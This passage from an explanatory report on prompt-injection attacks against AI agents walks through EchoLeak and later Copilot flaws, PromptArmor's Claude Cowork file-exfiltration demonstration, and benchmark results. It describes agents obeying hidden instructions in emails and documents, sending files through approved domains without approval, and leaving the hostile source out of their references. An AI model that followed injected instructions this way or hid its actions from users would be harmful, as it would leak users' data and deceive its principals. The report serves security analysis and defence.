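2. **The separation of outside and inside material.** Copilot put the stranger's email into the same prompt as the company's own documents.
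3. **The limit on what an email can influence.** The model followed the email's instruction to pick out sensitive information from the rest of the prompt.
4. **The filter on outgoing links.** Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the company from its answers, but it failed to recognise some ways of writing them. The answer could therefore include an image whose web address contained the stolen information.
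5. **The browser's list of approved sites.** The browser would load images only from approved addresses, most of them Microsoft's. One of these belonged to a Teams service that fetched pages from elsewhere on request, and it passed the information to the attacker's server.
6. **The references.** The email also told its reader not to mention it, so Copilot left it out of the sources it displayed.

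An earlier version of the attack required the employee to click a link. Using an image removed that step, because browsers load images automatically.

Ravia considers the third failure the most important and calls it an *LLM scope violation*. It is another example of the confused deputy problem, with a stranger in the salesman's role.

The first failure is hard to prevent with better filtering alone. Companies routinely email each other to ask for documents, and a classifier that blocked every such request would make Copilot much less useful. Ravia calls detection of this email "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)".

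An attacker using EchoLeak could take only what was in Copilot's prompt at the time, not everything the employee could open. The prompt included the earlier conversation and any documents Copilot had just retrieved. The attacker might have learned some prices if the designer had asked about paving suppliers, or everyone's salary if she had asked about labour costs.

The evidence that the attack worked is good because Aim Labs tested it on Microsoft's product and Microsoft accepted the report. Reddy and Gujral analyzed the attack but did not reproduce it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that let a hostile email gather information from a victim's inbox and needed a click only for the last step. EchoLeak differed in needing no click, but the earlier flaw weakens Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a working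 AI product. Willison, in a blog post that shares Ravia's title, saw EchoLeak as an extension of attacks already familiar from a dozen products.

### What the employee could have done

All of Willison's conditions for data theft held, because displaying an answer was enough to send data out. An employee could easily have believed that Copilot had no way to do this. Reddy and Gujral note that it couldn't send emails by itself and that only people inside the company could talk to it. The table lists what the employee couldn't see.

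| Hidden fact | Would knowing it have helped? |
|---|---|
| An email from outside could influence the answer to an unrelated question | Only if the employee had recognised this email and deleted it before using Copilot |
| Copilot could retrieve sensitive files that the employee had forgotten or never seen | Yes, but only to reduce the loss, by getting someone to restrict those files |
| Displaying an answer could send information to an outside server | Very little, since Aim Labs knew of no setting that would have prevented it |
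| Copilot had left the email out of its references | No, because the information had gone by the time the answer appeared |

Reading the email carefully would not have helped much either. It had no attachment or obvious threat, and the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Ravia concludes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, "no admin configuration or user behavior could have prevented the exploitation". An employee could still have avoided the attack by not using Copilot, but had no particular reason to stop using it.

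Matt Robb could have refused the permission that Muse relied on, but an employee exposed to EchoLeak would have needed Microsoft to fix the flaw, however well they understood retrieval, sharing and web images.

### Microsoft's fix and the customer's part

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, before the details became public on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. In its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft describes the flaw as "fully mitigated" and marks it as not exploited. CVE-2025-32711 is the flaw's identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

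*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares two official severity scores for the flaw. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5.

Ravia writes that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected", while *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports only that there was no known exploitation. The second claim is easier to defend, because Ravia doesn't explain how Microsoft checked, and the victim of a successful theft would have had little to report.

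It is less clear what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral report second-hand that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming messages, and that customers can stop it from using outside emails in some situations. They also argue that separating outside emails from internal documents could have blocked EchoLeak, but their summary table marks that defence as failing to stop the automatic theft. The same table lists strict limits on outgoing requests as successful. They ran no tests, so both judgements are unconfirmed, but the table fits Willison's view that the ability to send data out is the easiest of the three conditions to remove.

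The customer's part is to limit what Copilot can retrieve. Microsoft published a blueprint for reducing oversharing in the same month that Aim Labs reported the flaw. Following it would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack used the employee's legitimate access. But if the bookkeeper had moved the salary spreadsheet to a restricted site, Copilot could not have added it to the prompt in response to any question from the designer.

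Even with access restricted, an attacker could have stolen the designer's own email and her clients' files, because she needs them for her work. But restricting access also protects against a much more common event, in which one colleague asks an innocent question and learns another's salary. It is therefore worthwhile for a small firm even if no stranger ever attacks it.

Bargury is more sceptical and compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of "Whac-a-Mole". He advises companies to assume that agents will find it, and to focus on detecting this and reacting fast. This advice suits a curious colleague, whose searches an administrator might notice over several days, better than it suits EchoLeak, where one answer could complete the theft.

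### The flaws of 2026

Microsoft's fix closed EchoLeak, but researchers kept finding similar flaws. In June 2026, the security company Varonis published SearchLeak, an attack that could steal emails, meeting details and security codes sent by email. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes it as a one-click attack, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the victim only had to follow a link to microsoft.com. An employee who checked where the link led would probably have trusted it.

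Varonis considered SearchLeak critical, but Microsoft scored it 6.5 on the grounds that the victim had to click a link. The NVD scored it 7.5 on the assumption that the attack needed no action from the victim, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*. Varonis says the attack did require a click, and if so, the NVD's assumption was wrong. Even so, requiring one click is a weak safeguard when the link goes to a genuine Microsoft address.

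The team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, examined Copilot again that summer. On 3 December, Simonovich (2026) presented three more zero-click attacks in *ReLeak*. All began with an email, and Microsoft's classifier failed to stop them. The table compares them with the earlier flaws. The dates and details for ReLeak come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

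| Flaw | Fixed | Click needed | What carried the data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot email flaw in *Trust No AI* | July 2024 | Yes | A link in the answer |
| EchoLeak | May 2025 | No | An image, through a Teams service |
| SearchLeak | 2026 | Yes | A request from Microsoft's search engine, Bing |
| ReLeak, first attack | 15 November 2026 | No | An image, through Bing |
| ReLeak, second attack | 11 November 2026 | No | A link in a new document, which Microsoft's servers opened |
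| ReLeak, third attack | 17 September 2026 | No | Code that Copilot ran |

In four of the six, one of Microsoft's own services made the request that carried the data out. A list of approved addresses offers little protection if a service on the list will contact any other address. Microsoft can fix each service when someone reports it, but Copilot keeps gaining features, and each may give data another way out. Copilot was still vulnerable to prompt injection 18 months after the EchoLeak fix.

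The researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress". Cato sells AI security products, and its tests can't show how many other attacks Microsoft's defences stopped. Microsoft also fixed all three flaws within four months of the first report, and Cato knew of no affected customers. But the researchers needed only an email to get in, as they had in 2025.

In the third ReLeak attack, researchers got data out of the sandbox where Copilot can write and run small programs. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft's documentation described this sandbox as cut off from the outside network. Even a diligent administrator listing the ways Copilot could send information would have had good reason to leave the sandbox out.

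The second attack would have been hard to notice even as it happened. Copilot saved a document containing the link, and Microsoft's background systems could open that link after the conversation had ended. The request goes straight from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's, so a company that monitors its own network and laptops might see nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the same problem with Shadowleak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that OpenAI has since fixed. To detect such thefts, as Bargury advises, customers would need the vendor's records of outgoing requests.

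## Claude Cowork and a hostile document

An employee could stop EchoLeak only by avoiding Copilot. Anthropic asked users of Claude Cowork, its agent for people who don't program, to help protect themselves by watching for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Two days after Cowork launched, researchers demonstrated a theft that tests this advice.

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview, an early version meant to show how people use the product. At first it was available only on Macs and only to Max subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). Within a month Anthropic had extended it to Windows and all paid plans. Cowork does much the same work as the coding agent Claude Code, but instead of typing commands, users choose a folder and describe a task, such as sorting downloads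 or turning receipts into a spreadsheet. Anthropic's launch email, preserved on a Brookhaven National Laboratory mailing list (2026), suggested that users "Set a task and step away".

### What Cowork could reach

Anthropic promised in its launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), that Claude could not read or edit anything without the user's explicit permission and would ask before "any significant actions". The table combines the announcement with Anthropic's safety page as it stood in February.

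| Resource | What Cowork could do | What Anthropic advised |
|---|---|---|
| Folders | Read, edit, create and delete files in the folders the user chose | Keep financial documents and other sensitive files out, and consider a dedicated folder |
| Connectors | Use the services the user had linked to Claude | Use only trusted ones |
| Browser | Work on websites, if the user added Claude in Chrome | Limit it to trusted sites, and avoid sensitive tasks |
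| Network | Contact a restricted set of addresses, which the user could extend | Add only trusted sites |

Cowork enforced its limit on folders by running in a virtual machine that contained nothing from the user's disk except the chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder. Claude could not have reached a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS unless the token was in the chosen folder.

The network limit was meant to prevent exfiltration. Willison (2026) explains that, by default, Cowork could send web requests only to specific domains. The safety page called this access "intentionally restricted" but did not name the permitted domains. One of them was Anthropic's service, which Cowork cannot work without.

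### PromptArmor's demonstration

PromptArmor, which sells products for managing AI risk, published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* on 14 January, a date confirmed by @IT's *「Claude Cowork」にファイル流出の脆弱性 巧妙な間接的プロンプトインジェクションの具体的な中身* (2026). The researchers play an ordinary user who connects a folder of confidential property files, then uploads a Word document that looks like the skills people share on online forums. The document contains an instruction to the agent, formatted so that a human reader would almost certainly miss it.

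When the researchers asked Cowork to analyse the property files with this skill, it followed the hidden instruction and sent a loan document to an Anthropic account that stood in for the attacker's. The document contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval.

The file left through Anthropic's own service. The network filter checked where the file was going but not whose account would receive it. Microsoft's list of approved addresses had failed similarly in EchoLeak.

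This demonstration used Claude Haiku, a model less resistant to injection than Claude Opus 4.5. PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5 to send out customer records in Cowork, using a different document and a scenario about a developer building a tool. PromptArmor doesn't say how many attempts either test took, so the tests show that the theft was possible but not how often it would succeed. Neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic reports a real victim.

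The weakness was older than Cowork. PromptArmor credits the researcher Johann Rehberger with finding it in the Claude.ai chatbot and says Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) says it was discovered in Claude Code in October 2025. By either account, Anthropic offered Cowork to people without technical training while the weakness was known and unfixed.

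### Anthropic's response and later safeguards

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first emphasised the user's responsibility to monitor the agent. By 16 January, Anthropic had also promised to change the virtual machine. Its engineers described the repair in late May in *How we contain Claude across products*. A checkpoint inside the virtual machine now rejects any request to Anthropic's service that lacks that session's own token, so a stranger's account can no longer receive the files.

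The repair works even if the model follows the instruction and the user doesn't notice it, but it covers only one destination. The engineers write that they had thought of the approved list as a set of safe places to contact, but that each entry gives the agent every function available at that address. This undermines the advice to add only trusted sites, because an honest company may run a site where anyone can open an account and receive files. A user who trusts the company would have no reason to leave its site off the list.

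Cowork has changed considerably since then. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* as of late November 2026, sessions run in temporary environments on Anthropic's servers and reach the user's computer through the desktop app. Anthropic doesn't say on that page whether these environments have the same token check. The network restrictions don't cover web searches, connectors or Claude in Chrome.

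Users can now choose how closely to supervise Cowork:

- "Manually approve" is Anthropic's recommendation for sensitive files, unfamiliar tools and actions that are hard to undo.
- "Automatically approve" has Claude review each action and block any it considers unsafe. It doesn't review connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks them as destructive.
- "Skip all approvals" removes the checks on actions.

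The automatic review might have caught PromptArmor's upload, but it can miss things. In Claude Code, a comparable review missed about 17% of what Anthropic calls overeager actions, where the agent goes further than the user wanted. That figure doesn't measure attacks, and Cowork's rate may differ.

Cowork also asks before permanently deleting files, but this would not have stopped PromptArmor's upload. The deletion prompt also doesn't cover *computer use*, in which Claude operates the user's apps by clicking and typing. Computer use also lets the agent open or change files outside the connected folders, so a user who checks only the folder list would underestimate what the agent can reach.

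### What a user would have had to notice

A user would have needed to recognise four things to stop the theft in January. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (Willison, 2026) published screenshots of the interface on launch day. A sidebar listed the selected folders, connectors and working files, and the main panel showed the agent's commands in expandable blocks.

| What the user needed to notice | What the interface showed | Could a non-specialist have acted on it? |
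|---|---|---|
| The document was untrusted | The names of working files, without their origin | Only by remembering where it came from and knowing that a document can instruct an agent |
| The folder held sensitive files | The folder's name | Yes, by choosing another folder |
| An approved destination could receive the files | No warning that this was possible | No |
| The upload did not belong to the task | The command, inside an expandable block | Only by opening the block and understanding the command in time |

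The folder gave the user the best chance of limiting the harm, because they had chosen it and presumably knew what was in it. But advice to avoid financial documents is awkward for a product that Anthropic promoted for turning receipts into spreadsheets. The owner of the garden-design firm could partly follow it by copying this month's receipts into an empty folder and connecting only that folder. An attacker could then steal the receipts but not the client list.

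The document was harder to judge because opening it in Word would not have revealed the instruction. A careful reader could have checked the whole text and found nothing wrong. Refusing every file from a stranger would be safer, but people often want an agent to read files that others sent them.

Nobody could reasonably have expected a user to suspect the destination, since Anthropic's own engineers had not treated it as dangerous. A user who strictly followed the advice about trusted sites and added none would still have been exposed.

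On the last point, Anthropic's February page told users not to expect to check every command, and to ask instead whether Claude was accessing files or websites they hadn't mentioned. That is more realistic than checking every command, but in PromptArmor's test the stolen file was in the folder the user had asked Cowork to analyse, and it was sent to Anthropic. A user who asked those two questions could easily have found nothing unusual.

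The harmful command also looked like part of a normal session. On launch day, Willison asked Cowork which of his unpublished drafts were nearly ready, and it ran 44 web searches to find out. In *Claude Coworks*, the blogger thezvi passes on complaints from another early user, Claire Vo, that Cowork asked too often for permission to open files and displayed confusing technical detail. In PromptArmor's test, however, it uploaded a loan document without asking.

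A user who opened the right block and stopped the task, as Anthropic advised, might still have been too late, because the block could show an upload already under way. Checking the log afterwards may not help either. Anthropic's engineers warn that when hostile content gets an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

The virtual machine that isolated Cowork from the rest of the computer also prevented a company's security staff from using their software to monitor activity inside it. Anthropic let administrators retrieve event logs later, but its engineers concede that this is not the same as live monitoring.

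### Is it fair to ask users to watch?

On launch day, before PromptArmor had published anything, Willison objected to the advice. He did not think it "fair to tell regular non-programmer users to watch out" for signs of prompt injection. PromptArmor quoted him and agreed.

Anthropic's engineers have since made much the same argument about permission prompts. They write that an office worker without technical training shouldn't have to judge a shell command, and that the strength of an agent's isolation should match the user's ability to supervise it. Yet in November, Anthropic's safety page still told users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions and held them responsible for everything it did on their behalf. Anthropic also invites users, on its introductory page, to "step away, and come back to finished work", which they can't do while monitoring the agent.

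Technical experience doesn't guarantee that someone will notice an attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included a request to send login details for a cloud service to an outside server. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times. One employee's mistake doesn't show how often people fall for this, but the request was in plain text, so it was easier to spot than the hidden instruction in PromptArmor's document.

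There is still a good case for warning people. Willison himself credited Anthropic with honesty, because no company can guarantee that its filters will stop every future attack. People who don't know about the danger can't decide whether having Cowork tidy a folder is worth the risk. PromptArmor gave a similar reason for publishing its example, which it hoped would help users recognise the suspicious actions Anthropic warns about.

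Saying nothing about the risks would also leave the least experienced users worst off. Apostol quotes Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace, who points out that technically literate people know how to isolate an agent and avoid risky connectors, while Cowork's intended users generally don't. Some institutions therefore pass the warnings on to their users. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* says that staying alert matters more as users grant Claude more access.

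Willison's objection is strongest against advice that requires people to detect an attack as it happens, and much weaker against advice they can follow before the task starts. Choosing a folder without sensitive files takes no knowledge of prompt injection, and it limits the loss even if the user never notices the theft. The user has to keep sensitive files out of that folder afterwards, because old Cowork sessions could retain access to it.

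Anthropic already takes this approach to scheduled tasks, which can run while the user's computer is off. It acknowledges that nobody can monitor them in real time and advises users not to schedule work that involves sensitive files, purchases or sending messages. The same advice would suit anyone who gives Cowork a task and steps away.

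## Tests of agents that read hostile web pages and messages

PromptArmor's demonstration with Cowork did not show how often such attacks succeed. Other groups have since measured this by testing agents on large numbers of hostile pages and messages.

### Agents with a password vault

On 12 February 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a test called the Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure, or SCAM. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes 30 office scenarios in which an agent has email, a web browser and a vault of passwords. A simulated user makes an ordinary request, such as opening a document that a colleague has shared. The material the agent handles contains a danger, and nobody tells the agent to look for it. According to 1Password, the test ran in a sandbox, so no real password was at risk.

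In 1Password's benchmark, a model scored highest if it warned the user and refused, lower if it warned but went ahead, and lowest if it went ahead without detecting a problem. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* defines a critical failure as an action that could leak passwords, lose money or compromise a system. 1Password ran eight models through every scenario three times without special instructions, then three times with a "security skill", which is about 1,200 words of general advice.

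Without the skill, average scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, and every model had critical failures in every run. With it, all eight models scored between 94% and 100%, and total critical failures fell from 287 to 10. The introduction to Meller's post instead lists six models and says critical failures fell from 65 to 2. Those figures can't describe the full test, because the three weakest models alone had about 170 failures over three runs.

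In the shared-document scenario, the link led to a fake login page at an address resembling the company's own. Opus 4.6 opened the link, took the user's password from the vault and submitted it, and only then warned that the address was fake. With the skill, which includes a rule to check addresses before opening them, the model gave the warning while summarising the inbox and did not click anything.

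Most of the scenarios contain no prompt injection. The danger comes from the agent doing what the user asked, much as Muse gave Matt Robb's address to an ordinary buyer. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to forward meeting notes that include database passwords. All eight models forwarded them in every run without the skill, and six refused in every run with it.

Meller later told Help Net Security that 1Password's testing had found models "near-perfect at recognizing phishing". His post attributes that finding to a 2024 study of GPT-4, which was not among the eight models. In that study, GPT-4 caught 99.6% of the phishing sites, and 98.7% of the sites it flagged were phishing. SCAM measured what agents did with a dangerous page and did not test whether the same models would have recognised it if asked.

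1Password has a commercial interest in the result, because it is building a service that issues credentials to agents and already offers a way for Claude to obtain them session by session. But it published the scenarios, scoring and skill, so others can repeat the test. A greater weakness is that 1Password wrote both the test and the advice. The skill doesn't mention any of the scenarios, but Meller says one of its rules "cracked" the problem of the meeting notes, so the scenarios may not have been a fresh test of the advice. Meller's post also doesn't include a count of the harmless requests that the models refused, which matters because an agent that refused to open any link would avoid phishing but be of little use.

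### Recognising an attack and following it anyway

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in the same models. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes a browser agent and so also has a commercial interest. They assembled 38,675 attacked web pages, most of them built around injections found on live websites. Using a sample of these pages, fifteen models judged whether a page contained an injection and, in a separate test, carried out a user's task on it.

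In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, the same model had flagged that page in the detection test. This is better evidence than SCAM's that recognising an attack doesn't ensure safe behaviour. A likely reason is that the model is asked about an attack in the detection test, while the task directs its output towards something else. The model also did the two jobs separately, so it did not have its detection verdict when doing the task.

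A browser could run the detector first and withhold every page it flags. But GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at recognizing hostile pages, also flagged 14–15% of harmless ones, so a user would lose about one harmless page in seven. Two small detectors that Chen and colleagues trained for the purpose wrongly flagged only 1–7%, but their training and test pages came from the same collection, so they may do worse on other pages.

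### Success rates in 2026

A success rate means little without the number of tries and what counted as success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to make agents do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with AI companies and government institutes. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that used AI agents as attackers. The actions they tried to trigger were mostly harmless but irrelevant to the task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own results for Opus 4.6.

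| Test | Setting | Tries | Safeguards outside the model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Tools, coding and screen control; 13 models | About 272,000 in total | Simulated systems, not vendors' finished products | 0.5–8.5% of tries, depending on the model |
| Chen and colleagues | Web pages; seven models | 1 per task | No separate detector | 0.5–4% of tasks |
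| Chen and colleagues | The same tasks | Up to 64 per task | No separate detector | 31–95% of tasks |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Tools; Gemini 4 Argon | 150 per scenario | Off | 13% of scenarios |
| Kurakin and colleagues | The same scenarios | 320 per scenario | Off | 34% of scenarios |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Tools; Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 per scenario | On | 6 of 80 scenarios |
| VentureBeat | Screen control; Opus 4.6 | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
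| VentureBeat | Screen control; Opus 4.6 | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| VentureBeat | Screen control; Opus 4.6 | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| VentureBeat | Coding; Opus 4.6 | 200 | Off | 0% |

These rows can't be used to rank the models. Even within *BrowseSafe++*, one model's rate depends on how success is defined. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the original injections on at least 20% of pages when a judge counted any sign of compliance. The same injections succeeded on only 2% of tasks when the attacker's whole goal had to be met.

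Comparisons within one test are safer than comparisons between tests. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding but not while controlling a screen, so a good result for one use of a model doesn't carry over to another. In screen control, safeguards outside the model reduced the damage but didn't prevent most breaches. They worked better in an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, where Anthropic reported that they cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 8.0% to 1.4% when an adaptive attacker had 100 tries in each environment.

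Newer models do better on these tests. Anthropic described resistance to prompt injection as Opus 5's largest gain in agent tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no browser attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. In Gray Swan's test, 2.0% succeeded after 15 tries, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. From these numbers alone, readers can't tell whether the model resisted an attack or the surrounding software blocked it. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this only compares two of its own models, so customers can't learn from it how often attacks succeed.

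The information available to customers has also varied by developer. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of use, while OpenAI had published tests for one, using known attacks. It found none for Google's Gemini 3 models.

Testing models with known attacks makes them look safer than they are. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reproduced several published techniques against recent models, and none of 40 attempts worked. This suggests that older attacks become less effective over time, though the sample is small and compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Kurakin and colleagues likewise note that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

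Their own attackers wrote new text for each target and revised it after each failure. Almost nothing written by smaller Gemini models worked against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 tries, but attacks written by Argon itself succeeded in 13% of the scenarios. A measured success rate can therefore go out of date even if the agent doesn't change, because attackers get better models.

### From one hostile message to many

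A low rate still matters to an agent that reads many hostile items. Suppose each one succeeds with probability *p*. The agent resists one item with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* items with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Hostile items read | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

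Here *n* counts only hostile items, though most of what an agent reads is harmless. *BrowseSafe++* confirms that injections exist on live websites, but its collection started from pages that software had already marked as suspicious, so it can't show how common injections are.

The formula also assumes that every item has the same chance of success and that the result of one reveals nothing about the next. If an attacker sends two hundred copies of one email and the first fails, the others will probably fail too, so the true risk is closer to that of a few attempts. If the attacker instead uses each failure to write a better email, *p* rises and the true risk is higher than the formula gives.

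In the results from Chen and colleagues, the formula underestimates attack success against one model and overestimates it against another. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5. At that rate, the formula predicts success on 27% of tasks within 64 tries, but the revised attacks reached 65%. Against Sonnet 5, the starting rate was 2.05%, from which the formula predicts 73%, but the revised attacks reached only 31%. Sonnet 5 probably resisted almost any attack on some tasks and was easier to mislead on others, a difference that an average rate doesn't show.

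Older figures for Opus 4.5 show the same unevenness. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attack had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten, close to the reported figure, and 99% for 100, well above it.

In these tests, attackers could see how the agent responded. A stranger who emails the garden-design firm usually can't, but could buy the same product and test attacks on it in private. The firm would then see only one attempt, the finished message.

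An attacker could also send the same message to many customers. If it succeeds in 0.1% of mailboxes, sending it to 100,000 gives an expected 100 successes, even if the results aren't independent. An attacker can therefore profit from a success rate that looks negligible to each owner.

### One folder or a whole mailbox

Success rates don't measure what the attacker gains. Suppose the garden-design firm has two agents that use the same model. One can read a folder of this month's receipts but can't send anything out. The other can read the whole office mailbox and send email.

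| | Agent with one folder | Agent with the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who can supply a hostile item | Anyone whose file the staff save there | Anyone who knows the address |
| What an attacker could obtain | Nothing directly | Clients' letters and attachments |
| Which other accounts are at risk | None | Those that accept a password reset by email |
| What an attacker could do in the firm's name | Nothing directly | Write to clients, suppliers and staff |

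An agent with wider reach faces more attempts to mislead it, and a successful attempt can cause a greater loss. If the folder receives five hostile files in a year and the mailbox receives 200 hostile emails, then at *p* = 0.1% the chance of at least one success is 0.5% for the folder agent and 18% for the mailbox agent. Even if the folder agent used a model ten times easier to mislead, its chance would be only about 5%. The counts are invented and the formula is rough, but they show how limiting an agent's reach could protect the owner more than choosing a model that is harder to mislead.

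Taking away the folder agent's permission to send removes the worst outcomes, but the agent could still give a false answer. A hostile invoice might make it report the attacker's bank details as a supplier's, and the owner might then pay the attacker. Such attacks are also easier. In the 64-try test by Chen and colleagues, attacks that only had to change Sonnet 5's answer succeeded on 41% of tasks, compared with 8% for those that had to change something in an application.

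The owner might not notice a successful attack, either. In one of the competition's scenarios, a marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The owner would see a normal-looking summary and miss the deadline. The log might reveal the action, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs impractical to inspect. Approval prompts don't always solve the problem, as Yan's experiment showed.

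Okta's *Phishing the agent* (2026) describes a more extreme loss, in which a form on a mock website asked for an email address and an agent entered its email address, password, API key and GitHub token. The agent used an "uncensored" model, so the test is weak evidence about mainstream products, but the form could collect all four items only because the agent had access to them.

### Would it help to tell an agent what it holds?

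An owner could tell an agent that the mailbox receives password resets, or that clients' addresses are confidential. To test whether this helps, researchers would need to give the same agent the same hostile items with and without that information. None of the tests above was designed to make this comparison. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI) studied a related question, testing how three models handle sensitive data in realistic tasks. It considered company policies under which staff mark documents as internal and must not send them to outsiders.

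SCAM offers indirect evidence. 1Password changed only the agents' instructions, using a skill that told them to read material before sharing it, and most agents then noticed the passwords in the meeting notes. So prompting an agent to consider what it is about to send can change what it does. But the skill described how to check for danger, not what the agent had access to, and the user, not an attacker, asked the agent to forward the notes.

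*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports contrary evidence. Its models still resisted attacks when the researchers stripped down their standing instructions, and the paper concludes that the resistance comes from training. But because the attacks failed even with the reduced instructions, the experiment could not show whether better instructions would help against stronger attacks.

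Telling a model what data it is handling could plausibly help it resist some attacks. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for their injected instructions because a model that has accepted such an instruction may still refuse to do something it recognises as dangerous. A model told that a file contains clients' addresses has more reason to refuse to send it to a stranger. That kind of information would do little against an instruction to mark an email as read, which looks harmless whatever the mailbox contains.

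A description could also help the attacker. Participants in the competition knew the exact action they had to trigger, but Dziemian and colleagues note that a real attacker would first have to find out details such as the names of the agent's tools. An attacker with some way to receive the answer could inject an instruction for the agent to repeat its description.

The description can't be more accurate than the owner's knowledge, either. The owner of the garden-design firm would list the mailbox and the shared folder, not the ten other systems the agent could reach through them. An agent that relied on this list might treat the hosting password in the spreadsheet as ordinary text. A useful experiment would therefore compare three agents, one with no description, one with a complete description and one with the partial list a typical owner would write. It would count both successful attacks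 and refusals of harmless requests.
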